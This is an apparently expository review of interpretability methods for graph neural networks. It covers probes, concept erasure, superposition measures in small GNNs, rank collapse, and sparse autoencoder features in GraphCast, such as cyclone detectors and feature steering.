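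The choice of probe matters less when researchers use the same kind to compare two networks. Spiridonov and colleagues found that much larger decoders recovered more of the input than a linear decoder, but in 18 of 20 cases both gave the same result for whether the trained or the random layer preserved more.

Graph theory also offers cases where the right answer to a probe is known. The 1-WL test repeatedly relabels every node according to its own label and those of its neighbours, and ordinary message passing can't distinguish graphs that this test can't. *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) probed embeddings for the number of connected components. R² was 0.23 on random problems but −0.01 on graphs that the test can't distinguish. It rose to 0.51 when the embeddings also included information about each node's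 position. The probe's failure on the indistinguishable graphs is reassuring, because success there would have required a leak.

**Removing the property.** None of these controls tests whether the output depends on the property. That requires an intervention. Suppose a probe has found a direction $w$ of length one. Replacing every node's embedding by

$$h_v' = h_v - (w^\top h_v)\,w$$

sets its activation along $w$ to zero and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so the procedure repeats until linear probes do no better than chance. The altered embeddings then go through the remaining layers. If the predictions change much more than they do after the removal of the same number of random directions, the later layers were using something in those directions.

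*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) extends removal to nonlinear traces in text embeddings. After it erased gender from short biographies, three kinds of nonlinear probe recovered gender with at most 3.1 points more accuracy than always guessing the majority. The same kinds of probe could still identify a person's profession about 73–75% of the time. Testing several probes is important because one may detect a property that another misses.

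In a GNN, the property has to be removed from all nodes, because the next layer would otherwise restore it from unaltered neighbours. Even then, correlated properties are a problem. In Grid-House, removing the directions that predict the number of squares would also remove most of the information about the grid, so accuracy would fall whether or not the network counts squares. The ClinTox network is a better candidate, because average degree is easy to read in its second dense layer and no longer readable in its last. Removing average degree from the second dense layer and measuring the change in predicted toxicity would test the claim that the network relies on it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues left such experiments on graph models to future work, and Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues did not report any.

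## Overlapping feature directions in small trained networks

Properties in a layer often share directions, so removing one also alters the others that share its direction. A layer with 16 neurons has at most 16 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than 16 features, some must overlap. This overlap is called superposition. It is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated properties and so can't be reliably named after just one.

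### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones in directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs with opposite directions within each pair. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

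Two features can share one dimension if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a network stores two features that are never negative as the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. When only one feature is active, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ exactly and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$ exactly. But if $f_1$ is 0.8 and $f_2$ is 0.5, the readouts are 0.3 and 0. This error is called interference, and it matters less the more rarely the features are active together.

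A linear readout does much worse. If the two features are independent and have equal variance, its best estimate of $f_1$ is half of $h$ plus a constant, which explains only half of the variance in $f_1$. So a linear probe can score poorly on a feature that the next layer's ReLU could recover. For this reason, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define features as superposed when their directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind can recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

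A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out. For example, if two features are perpendicular to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Detecting superposition requires comparing feature directions with each other, not with the neuron axes.

### Two ways to extract a direction

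Pertl and colleagues did this for GCNs, GINs and GATs on synthetic graphs, where they knew which concepts the task required. They extracted directions in two ways.

After pooling, they used class centroids. A class's centroid is the average graph vector over all held-out graphs that belong only to that class. At the nodes, they used probe normals, which are the weight vectors of logistic probes, scaled to length one.

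A network doesn't learn every concept in every run, and the direction for an unlearned concept would be mostly noise. So Pertl and colleagues kept a centroid only if the network recognised at least half of the graphs in that class and mistook fewer than half of them for any one other class. They kept a probe if its AUC was at least 0.60, which is not much better than guessing.

### Three measures of overlap

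Write $C$ for the matrix whose $k$ rows are the feature directions. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the rows extend along perpendicular axes, and $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ is each axis's share of the total. The first two measures are

$$\mathrm{EffRank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \mathrm{SI} = \frac{k}{\mathrm{EffRank}}.$$

The effective rank estimates how many axes the features use. The superposition index (SI) is the number of features per axis, and it equals 1 when the feature directions are perpendicular and equal in length.

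The third measure, Welch-normalised overlap (WNO), concerns the angles. Let $\overline{\cos^2}$ be the average squared cosine over all pairs of features, and $r$ the effective rank rounded up. Random directions in $r$ dimensions average $1/r$. The lowest possible average is the Welch bound, $\mu^2 = \max\big(0, \tfrac{k-r}{r(k-1)}\big)$. The overlap places the observed value between the two:

$$\mathrm{WNO} = \frac{\overline{\cos^2} - \mu^2}{1/r - \mu^2}.$$

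A value of 0 is the best possible packing, 1 is what random directions would give, and anything above 1 is worse than random.

Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have two singular values, both equal to $\sqrt{1.5}$. Each is half of the total, so the effective rank is $\exp(\ln 2) = 2$ and the index is 3/2 = 1.5. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the average squared cosine is 0.25. The Welch bound is also (3 − 2)/(2 × 2) = 0.25, so the overlap is 0.

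An overlap of 0 can still hide features that coincide. Suppose four features lie in a plane, two pointing right and two pointing up. Their average squared cosine is 1/3, exactly the Welch bound for four vectors in two dimensions, although each feature has an identical twin. *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) describes the general weakness, which is that the bound measures a set of vectors only as a whole. Vectors reach it whenever they cover the space evenly in all directions, an arrangement called a tight frame. (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove that features in toy models form tight frames once they have used up the available capacity.)

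The rounding causes another problem when there are few features. If the three vectors tilt slightly out of their plane, the effective rank rises just above 2 and $r$ becomes 3. The angles barely change, but the random baseline becomes 1/3, the Welch bound becomes 0, and the overlap jumps from 0 to about 0.75.

All classes may share a large common component, so Pertl and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average centroid before computing the effective rank. Three perpendicular centroids of equal length then become the three vectors of the example, with an index of 1.5. For 16 classes, the lowest possible index is 16/15, or about 1.07, so the correction hardly matters.

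### Width and the PAIRWISE task

The PAIRWISE dataset consists of chains of 20 nodes. Each node has one of 16 types or none, and a chain belongs to class $k$ if two adjacent nodes both have type $k$. All chains have the same structure, so a chain's class depends only on its node types. Pertl and colleagues trained networks with two message-passing layers. They kept the first layer at 16 neurons, varied the width of the second, and repeated every setting with 16 random seeds.

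They found that as the second layer widened, the index and the overlap first fell, then rose near a width of 16, and then fell again.

Their explanation is that extra width gives existing features room to spread out but also makes new ones easier to form, and that near width 16, new features take up the added room faster than the old ones can spread. In support of this, the peak usually came when the number of learned features levelled off and the test loss stopped improving. But because of the filter, wider networks are also measured on more features, including some they have only just learned. Tracking only the features that pass the filter at every width would show whether the old directions moved closer together.

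Class centroids ended up close to the ideal packing in wide networks. The directions found by the node-level probes, for "this node has type $t$" and "a neighbour has type $t$", often still overlapped as much as random directions, or more. Pertl and colleagues conclude that the readout largely resolves the superposition that remains in the last node layer.

That is plausible, but the comparison changes several things at once. The centroids and probes describe different concepts and are extracted by different methods. The node layer also has more to represent, since 16 types give 32 such properties. Fitting probes for the 16 classes to the pooled vectors would at least remove the difference in method.

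### Cycles and the CONJUNCTION task

CONJUNCTION tests features of graph structure. Each graph contains cycles of three to six nodes, with random bridges between them, and each node's only input is its degree. Label A applies if the graph has both a triangle and a hexagon, and label B if it has both a square and a pentagon. Pertl and colleagues trained three-layer networks with 16 neurons per layer, using 250 seeds for each architecture. They fitted node probes for properties such as "inside a triangle" and graph probes for properties such as "contains a triangle".

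The table gives the share of runs in which at least one pair of the four directions was nearly collinear, with an absolute cosine above 0.9. Directions that point in nearly opposite ways also count as shared because the cosine's sign is ignored.

| Network and pooling | Nodes, before pooling | Graph vector, after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, mean | 87.8% | 44.9% |
| GCN, maximum | 78.8% | 20.2% |
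| GIN, mean | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| GIN, maximum | 41.2% | 9.2% |
| GAT, mean | 64.1% | 10.0% |
| GAT, maximum | 63.0% | 12.2% |

Four features fit easily into 16 dimensions, so a narrow layer can't explain the overlap. Many of the runs with high overlap were also highly accurate. Random directions in 16 dimensions would produce a nearly collinear pair in fewer than one run in 100,000. But if the node embeddings effectively used only three dimensions, random directions would produce such a pair in nearly half of the runs.

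The pattern of overlap is better evidence against chance. At the nodes, triangles most often align with squares, and pentagons with hexagons. Pertl and colleagues explain this with closed walks, which are walks that return to their starting node. A network with $L$ layers can use only walks of length up to about $2L + 1$, so all four cycle detectors must use the same few counts. In an isolated pentagon, each node has 6 closed walks of length four and 20 of length six. In an isolated hexagon, each node has 6 and 22. The clearest difference is at length five, where each pentagon node has 2 and each hexagon node has none. Detectors built from such similar counts will tend to point in similar directions.

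This can't be the exact mechanism because, as with the house rule, message passing can't distinguish a separate triangle from a separate hexagon, even though only the triangle has closed walks of length three. *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* (Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis, 2025) links node embeddings to the walks that start at a node, which don't have to return to it.

The networks more likely rely on the bridges, whose end nodes have a higher degree. This would also make cycles of nearby lengths look alike. Suppose a pentagon and a hexagon each have one bridge, with similar surroundings on the other side. The bridge node and its two neighbours on the cycle have exactly the same embeddings in both shapes, because a three-layer network only passes information three steps, and the shapes don't differ within that range of these nodes. Only the pentagon's other two nodes can reveal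 its length.

A nearly collinear pair may also be a single feature rather than two. For example, a network could have one direction that is high for triangles and squares and low for pentagons and hexagons. If each cycle length has equally many nodes, this direction detects triangles with an AUC of 0.83, because it ranks triangle nodes above two thirds of the others and ties them with the rest. It detects squares equally well. Both probes would pass the filter and find the same direction, even though the network has only one feature, for short cycles. In 15.1% of the GCN runs with mean pooling, all four directions were nearly collinear, which looks more like one general signal about cycles than four packed features.

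### What pooling changes

Pooling can change these node features. In GINs with mean pooling, the feature directions for triangles and hexagons aligned after pooling, which matches label A, while those for squares and pentagons pointed in opposing directions. Pertl and colleagues argue that this arrangement helps the network reject graphs with only one of the required cycles. The alignment of triangles and hexagons may partly come from the data, since every graph with label A contains both and a probe for one can use traces of the other.

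Averaging can't separate directions that coincide exactly, because the pooled vector's activation along a direction is the average of the nodes' activations along it. The graph-level features must therefore come from smaller differences between nodes, which the ReLU after pooling and the final linear layer can combine. So a researcher who examines the last node layer may find a feature for short cycles, while one who examines the pooled vector of the same network may find a feature for "triangle with hexagon", and both can be right about their layer. The node embeddings are more useful for questions about atoms or motifs, and the pooled vector for questions about the evidence behind a class.

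The type of pooling also affects the layer before it. With maximum pooling, one neuron can't indicate that a graph has both a triangle and a hexagon, because only the larger activation is kept. Training should therefore favor putting them on different neurons. At the nodes, the share of runs with a nearly collinear pair fell by 1.1 percentage points for GAT and 3.2 for GIN, which is within the noise for 250 runs. The 9-point drop for GCN is more convincing. After pooling, the share fell for GCN but rose for GIN and GAT, so maximum pooling doesn't reduce overlap in general.

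To study the step from mean to maximum more gradually, Pertl and colleagues went back to PAIRWISE and used a power mean. For activations that are not negative, it is

$$y = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{v} x_v^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

If one node in four has an activation of 1 and the others have 0, the result is 0.25 for $p = 1$ (the ordinary mean), 0.5 for $p = 2$, and 0.84 for $p = 8$. It approaches the maximum of 1 as $p$ grows.

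Pertl and colleagues measured how closely features follow single neurons with an alignment index, the largest absolute entry of a feature's direction divided by its length. Alignment generally rose with the power mean's exponent $p$. Using the power mean for the final pooling step mainly affected the graph vector, while using it inside the last message-passing layer also aligned the node features and reduced the number of features per axis there. Alignment rises because for $p$ above 1, larger activations receive larger gradients, so training strengthens the neurons that already respond most. Stronger alignment would help with naming neurons. However, the paper gives $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the index for random directions in $d$ dimensions, but that is the minimum. In 16 dimensions the minimum is 0.25, and a random direction scores about 0.5, so a moderate index is weak evidence that a feature follows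 a single neuron.

### Rank collapse

The directions may also overlap because the whole layer uses fewer dimensions than it has neurons. Pertl and colleagues counted the singular values of the pooled embeddings that were at least 0.0001 times the largest. They called a run collapsed if this count was lower than the number of learned features. For example, if 16 class centroids lie in 8 dimensions, the index must be at least 2, however the network arranges them.

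In some PAIRWISE runs with a 16-neuron layer, the rank rose to 16. In others it stayed lower, sometimes far below the number of classes, and accuracy was still high. High accuracy is possible at low rank because even in a plane, if the points for 16 classes are spread evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. Graphs that belong to several classes at once are harder to place, but they are rare when few nodes have a type.

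The ReLU is one cause of collapse. If a neuron's value before the last ReLU is negative for every graph, the ReLU sets it to zero for every graph, and a dimension disappears. Replacing this ReLU with a leaky one, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero, made such dead neurons much less common.

The second proposed cause is the loss function, which penalises a positive score for an absent class and so pushes class directions more than 90 degrees apart. This can trap a network in a plane, as with the three vectors at 120 degrees. Tilting one of them out of the plane by 30 degrees reduces its angle to the other two to about 116 degrees. This raises the loss at first, so gradient descent pushes the vector back, even if using a third dimension would eventually lower the loss.

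Pertl and colleagues saw more collapse in narrow layers and in tasks with more features. Part of this follows from their definition, since a layer with 10 neurons and 16 learned features counts as collapsed regardless of training. The runs with 16 neurons for 16 classes are better evidence because full rank was possible in them.

Research on deep GNNs uses the same term for something slightly different. Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, show that repeated aggregation pulls node embeddings into a low-dimensional subspace that depends on the type of aggregation, not on the trained weights. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) explains that in the extreme case of rank one, all neurons carry the same information, so a single number per node could replace the embedding. This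 collapse occurs across node embeddings and grows with depth, whereas Pertl and colleagues found collapse across the pooled vectors of different graphs, in shallow networks.

Low rank also relates to accuracy differently in deep node classifiers than in the shallow PAIRWISE networks. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* covers GCNs and GATs with 2 to 24 layers, each trained separately on one of seven real datasets. The logarithm of the effective rank minus one, computed on the last hidden layer, had an average correlation of 0.91 with accuracy. A low rank in a deep node classifier therefore suggests low accuracy, although the correlation doesn't prove that the low rank causes the errors. In the shallow PAIRWISE networks, a low rank mostly means that the features are harder to tell apart.

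### From toy tasks to real graphs

Pertl and colleagues recommend modestly wider layers, leaky ReLUs and sharper pooling to make GNNs easier to interpret without a loss of accuracy. Their evidence comes from small tasks with a handful of clean concepts, whereas a network trained on molecules has to represent many more concepts, which vary widely in frequency and importance. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their own toy models.

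The measures are also harder to apply outside a toy task, because they need a list of features. In PAIRWISE, the task defines the list, but for a molecule classifier a researcher has to write it, and the index depends on which features they include. Suppose a layer has three perpendicular features and an index of 1. If the list contains one of them twice under different names, such as "ring" and "aromatic" in a dataset where all rings are aromatic, the index rises to 1.35 even though the network has not changed.

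A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of features in advance because it learns its own dictionary of directions from the activations. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates the number of features in a layer from the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations, but the estimate depends on how well the autoencoder's dictionary matches the network's features.

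## Sparse autoencoder features in the middle layer of GraphCast

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each embedding from a few of the directions in its dictionary. MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, and found features that track tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers. They could make a hurricane in the forecast stronger or weaker by changing one feature.

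### How GraphCast works

GraphCast forecasts the weather for the whole globe six hours ahead. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (*GraphCast*, 2022) trained it on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The input is the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, on a grid of about a million points a quarter of a degree apart. Each state has 227 variables per point: five at the surface, such as temperature and pressure, and six more, such as wind and humidity, at each of 37 pressure levels. The input also includes information that needs no forecasting, including latitude and longitude, the local time, the time of year, incoming sunlight and whether a point is land or sea. GraphCast predicts the change in the 227 variables and adds it to the current state. For a ten-day forecast, it does this 40 times, using its own previous forecasts as input.

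Most of the computation happens on a smaller mesh. An encoder layer passes information from the grid points to nearby mesh nodes, 16 message-passing layers update the mesh, and a decoder layer carries the result back to the grid. The mesh starts as an icosahedron with 12 nodes. Splitting every triangle into four, six times in a row, gives 40,962 nodes. The final mesh keeps the edges from every stage, so the nodes from early stages have long edges as well as short ones and act as hubs for long-range communication. The number of edges per node follows from this construction:

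| Stage at which the node appears | Number of nodes | Incoming edges per node |
|---|---|---|
| Icosahedron | 12 | 35 |
| First split | 30 | 36 |
| Second split | 120 | 30 |
| Third split | 480 | 24 |
| Fourth split | 1,920 | 18 |
| Fifth split | 7,680 | 12 |
| Sixth split | 30,720 | 6 |

This adds up to 327,660 directed edges. Every node and every edge has an embedding of 512 numbers. In each layer, GraphCast first computes a message for every edge and then updates the nodes and edges:

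$$m_{uv} = \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{edge}}(e_{uv}, h_u, h_v), \qquad h_v \leftarrow h_v + \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{node}}\Big(h_v, \sum_u m_{uv}\Big), \qquad e_{uv} \leftarrow e_{uv} + m_{uv}.$$

Here $e_{uv}$ is the embedding of the edge from $u$ to $v$, and each MLP is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Each of the 16 layers has its own weights.

Single neurons in these embeddings are hard to interpret. Tempest and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on the last layer of a smaller GraphCast. When they fitted it to the area around a low-pressure trough over North America, the first direction seemed to follow mid-latitude waves. When they fitted it to an area around the Sahel, the first direction followed humidity. Neurons 464 and 360 were among the six largest contributors to both directions, and neuron 360 was also often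 strongly active over most of Africa.

### Collecting the activations

MacMillan and Ouellette ran the full-size GraphCast on 40 years of ERA5 data, with one state every six hours from 1979 to 2019. For each state, they ran one forecast step and used hooks to copy the node embeddings after each of the 16 layers. With about 58,440 states and 40,962 embeddings per state, this gave 2.39 billion vectors for each layer.

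At two bytes per number, storing one layer takes

$$2.39 \times 10^9 \times 512 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.4 \text{ terabytes},$$

and storing all 16 takes about 39 terabytes. The mesh has eight times as many edges as nodes, so the edge embeddings would add nearly 20 terabytes per layer. This is one of the two reasons MacMillan and Ouellette give for leaving them out. The other is that node embeddings are the closer counterpart of the residual stream in language models, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, for which other researchers had developed the SAE methods. They acknowledge that edge embeddings also carry information from layer to layer, so a complete account of GraphCast would have to include them.

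Running only one step per state also means the SAE learned its dictionary entirely from embeddings of ERA5 weather. In a ten-day forecast, GraphCast takes its own output as input, and that output becomes blurrier with time, according to Lam and colleagues. The SAE may describe those later embeddings less well, which matters for the ten-day hurricane experiment.

### Learning the dictionary

The type of SAE they used comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who developed their training recipe on language models. For an embedding $h$, it computes

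$$\alpha = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\alpha + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets all others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction, a unit-length column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and sums the results. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to bring $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible.

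In a small example, each embedding has two numbers, the dictionary has three directions 120 degrees apart, $k = 1$, and there is no offset. The directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the encoder scores each one by its dot product with the embedding. For the embedding (0.9, 0.1), the scores are 0.9, −0.36 and −0.54. TopK keeps only the first, so the reconstruction is (0.9, 0) and the error is (0, 0.1).

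Older SAEs use a ReLU instead of TopK and add a penalty on the sum of the activations. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be strong. TopK avoids this problem and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly. With $k = 32$, storing a node's 32 activations and their 32 feature indices takes about 128 bytes, compared with 1,024 bytes for the full embedding.

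Large dictionaries tend to accumulate dead features, which are never among the top $k$. A feature that TopK never selects does not affect the reconstruction, so training has no signal for improving it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features could die if they did nothing about it. Their remedy, which MacMillan and Ouellette adopted, is an auxiliary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\big\|(h - \hat{h}) - \tilde{h}\big\|^2.$$

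The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The vector $\tilde{h}$ is a second reconstruction that uses only the 512 highest-scoring dead features to approximate the error left by the first reconstruction. The dead features learn to reconstruct what the active ones miss, until some of them score high enough to enter the top $k$. For GraphCast, a feature counted as dead if TopK had not selected it for any of the last 5 million embeddings, equivalent to about 122 global weather states.

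MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs with dictionaries of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features and with $k$ set to 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256. The reconstruction error took at least 20 years of data to level off, and it fell steadily as $k$ rose. Among the sparsest SAEs, a larger dictionary made no measurable difference to the error. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this may be because those SAEs never revived all their dead features. Most of their examples come from an SAE with 4,096 features and $k = 32$, which represents each embedding with fewer than 1% of its features.

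They trained all of these on layer 8, which they chose because it is in the middle of the network. They had collected activations from all 16 layers but did not compare layer 8 with any other. Gao and colleagues picked a layer three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 family, hoping to find many features there that were not yet specialised for the output. In GraphCast, the same fractions would give layer 12 or 13. The results below therefore describe what an SAE can find at layer 8, but they are no evidence that the middle is the best place to look.

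It is also unclear how much of the information GraphCast needs is in the 32 active features. For language models, Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the predictions worsened. With an SAE of 16 million features, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The equivalent test for GraphCast would be to run the last eight layers on reconstructed embeddings and measure the increase in forecast error.

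### Daily and seasonal features

Researchers can often name a language model's features by reading the texts that activate them. Weather features are harder to name, because researchers disagree even about what counts as a coherent structure. MacMillan and Ouellette therefore first averaged each feature's activation over the globe at every time step and looked for regular cycles. They found clear peaks at periods of half a day, a day, half a year and a year. The half-day and half-year peaks arise because a feature, such as one for daytime heating over land, can be active on one side of the planet and then again on the other.

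Several of the daily features have a plausible meaning. Feature 3614 follows the intertropical convergence zone, a belt of heavy rain near the equator, and feature 2359 is active in dry ocean regions. Feature 356 responds to rainforests during their local daytime, mainly the Amazon but also those of Africa and Indonesia. Among the annual features, feature 655 follows the seasonal movement of desert heating.

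The most surprising features, 1710 and 1437, rise and fall over the year with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice. GraphCast has no sea-ice variable in its input or output, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it must infer the ice's extent. They add that they have shown only a correlation.

That caution is justified because GraphCast receives the time of year, latitude, sunlight and the land-sea mask. A feature for "polar ocean in late winter" could be built from these inputs alone, and it would follow the sea ice in an average year without any information about the ice. A better test would compare the feature with departures from the seasonal average. If it is weaker than usual in years with unusually little ice, and in the places where the ice is missing, these seasonal and geographic inputs can't explain it. Even then, the feature could be following cold surface air, which usually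 accompanies sea ice and is one of GraphCast's inputs.

The random-weight control is another reason for caution about the cycles in general. MacMillan and Ouellette trained another SAE on a GraphCast with random weights and also found daily and seasonal peaks, because the weather data already contain these cycles. The 20 most active features of the random network mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while those of the trained network looked much more like atmospheric patterns. This difference is encouraging, but it rests on comparing maps by eye. Running the cyclone probes described in the next part on the random network's features would allow a quantitative comparison.

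### Features locked to the mesh

Some features reflect the model's architecture more than the weather. When MacMillan and Ouellette averaged activations over time, they found features that mark out the triangles of GraphCast's mesh. They call these grid-locked features and consider them undesirable for interpretation.

Such features might exist because nodes have different numbers of edges. GraphCast sums the incoming messages at each node, which means 36 messages for a node from the first split and six for a node from the last. Their embeddings will differ even in identical weather unless the network learns to cancel the difference. The SAE treats all nodes alike, and the mesh never changes, so the same difference appears in all 58,440 states. A feature that encodes it will reduce the reconstruction error.

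These features may help later layers distinguish between the hubs, which carry information over long distances. MacMillan and Ouellette left open whether grid-locked features help or harm the forecast. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (2026) has since reported that features tied to the mesh can be causally important for GraphCast's forecast skill, even though they have no conventional physical meaning. A researcher who ranks features by how physical their maps look will therefore place some that matter to the forecast at the bottom.

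### Cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking

MacMillan and Ouellette searched for features that respond to particular weather events, using a dataset in which volunteers had marked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking events on weather maps. They transferred the marks for 2019–2021 to the mesh and fitted a separate logistic probe to each feature. Each probe uses one activation $\alpha$ to predict whether a node is inside an event, with probability $\sigma(a\alpha + b)$. Only $a$ and $b$ are trained, so the probe can't combine features, and a good score is due to that single feature.

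They scored the probes with F1, which combines missed nodes and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{2 \times \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}.$$

For cyclones, the best feature was number 3243, with an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The feature's average map matched the cyclone regions of all the major ocean basins, and it followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019.

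The F1 of 0.48 is calculated over mesh nodes rather than storms, so it can understate how well the feature detects cyclones. A cyclone 400 km across covers only about ten mesh nodes, most of them near its edge. MacMillan and Ouellette labelled a node "no cyclone" if the transfer to the mesh gave it a value between 0 and 1, as happens at the edge of a marked area. If only five of a storm's ten nodes are labelled as cyclone, a feature that is active on all ten scores 0.67, even though it has found the storm.

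MacMillan and Ouellette call the neuron's score essentially random, but it is 50 times the F1 of a probe that always predicts a cyclone, which is only 0.0002 because there are about 10,000 negative nodes for each positive one. A neuron that detects half of the cyclone nodes and gives false alarms on 1% of the others would be far better than chance, but it would score only 0.01 and be useless as a detector. The training loss balances the two classes, so it favours a threshold with many false alarms. If the probes were scored at that threshold, it would lower the F1 of a neuron, which is nearly always active to some degree, more than that of a sparse feature, which is zero at most nodes. The SAE feature is clearly the better cyclone detector, but the 48-to-1 ratio between the scores probably exaggerates its advantage.

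*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* repeated the experiment with a different record of storms. It used the same SAE design and trained five SAEs on layer 8 that differed only in their random seeds. The best cyclone feature had a median F1 between 0.345 and 0.512, depending on the seed. In the most successful SAE, the second-best feature scored only 0.203, while in another the top two were 0.027 apart. A cyclone feature thus appears reliably, but how much of the cyclone signal it captures depends partly on the seed. Feature numbers also don't correspond between SAEs. For example, feature 1710 follows sea ice in MacMillan and Ouellette's SAE but is the second-best cyclone feature in one of these five.

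The same study followed its best feature through Hurricane Dorian in 2019. The feature was weak and patchy while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.846 when Dorian was mature, and faded near the storm's end. It seems to respond more to an organised storm than to any area on an official cyclone track.

MacMillan and Ouellette also trained five SAEs on each of the other 15 layers and compared each one's best position feature with the cyclones' positions at that moment and six hours later. The features matched the later position better than the current one only from layer 8 onward. Layer 8, the middle layer they had picked, is therefore where the cyclone features start to describe the forecast more than the input. Decoding each layer's embeddings into weather maps shows a related, gradual change.

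Atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of moist air that carry much of the water vapour from the tropics towards the poles, were easier to find without an SAE. The best single neuron had an F1 of 0.30, and only one of the SAEs did worse. MacMillan and Ouellette think this is because rivers correlate strongly with the amount of water vapour, which is useful in many parts of the model. However, one of the best SAE features, number 1820, was more specific. During a river that hit the western United States in February 2019, it was active where large amounts of vapour were moving, not simply wherever the air was moist.

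No feature scored above 0.1 for blocking events, in which a high-pressure system stays in place for days and diverts the weather around it. This is possibly because blocks are defined partly by their persistence, and GraphCast receives only two states, six hours apart. It can forecast the next six hours from the pressure and wind without recording how long the high has been there.

The SAE itself may also be a reason. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) argues that the usual encoder is too simple for phenomena that appear only past a threshold. It replaces the ReLU with a separate learned curve for each feature and tests the new SAE on SONNY, a weather model built on a transformer rather than a GNN. One of the new features was active over western Europe during the heatwave of June 2019, in the area of a blocking high. The best match from an ordinary SAE was 51 degrees away, over the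 Middle East. In the new SAE, 4.8% of features were dead, compared with 44.5% in the ordinary SAE.

The heatwave result is worth testing on GraphCast, but the comparison of dead features is weak evidence against ordinary SAEs. Cheon counted a feature of the new type as alive if its learned curve was large enough, but counted an ordinary feature as alive if it was ever active. His ordinary SAE also lacked the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues used when training a dictionary of 16 million features, only 7% of which were dead. Cheon's ordinary SAE still explained slightly more of the variance in the activations, 86.6% compared with 84.2% for the new type.

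### Feature splitting

Dictionaries of 2,048 and 4,096 features gave the best cyclone scores, and larger ones did worse. MacMillan and Ouellette suspect the cause is feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a large SAE might have one feature for Atlantic hurricanes and another for Pacific typhoons.

Splitting lowers the F1 scores of individual features even when the layer and the total information in the dictionary stay the same. Suppose one feature is active on all cyclone nodes and nowhere else, which gives an F1 of 1. If it splits into two features that each cover half of those nodes, each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. With four equal parts, it is 0.4. A probe that could use several features at once would recover the full score, and running one on the larger dictionaries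 would show whether splitting explains their lower scores.

The size of the dictionary partly determines whether "tropical cyclone" is one feature or a family of features in layer 8, and there may be no correct size. Scores for atmospheric rivers showed no clear trend across dictionary sizes. Their features may not split in the same way, or their strong link with water vapour may keep the scores similar.

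### Strengthening and weakening Hurricane Ida

A feature that matches cyclones on a map may still play no role in forecasting them. MacMillan and Ouellette also worried that feature 3243 could be a superficial detector, such as one that responds to strong rotation at certain latitudes, so they changed its activation during a forecast.

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and passing $\hat{h}$ to the next layer would change the forecast even without an intervention. To avoid this, they kept the error, $h - \hat{h}$, and added it back after the change. They multiplied the activation $\alpha_f$ of the cyclone feature by $1 + \gamma$ and left all other features alone. Since the decoder is linear, everything else cancels, and the modified embedding is

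$$h_{\text{mod}} = h + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,w_f,$$

where $w_f$ is the feature's direction. With $\gamma = 0$, the model runs exactly as before. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the feature is 10% stronger at every node where it is active, and all other nodes keep their embeddings. The method can therefore strengthen an existing storm, but it can't create one where the feature is zero.

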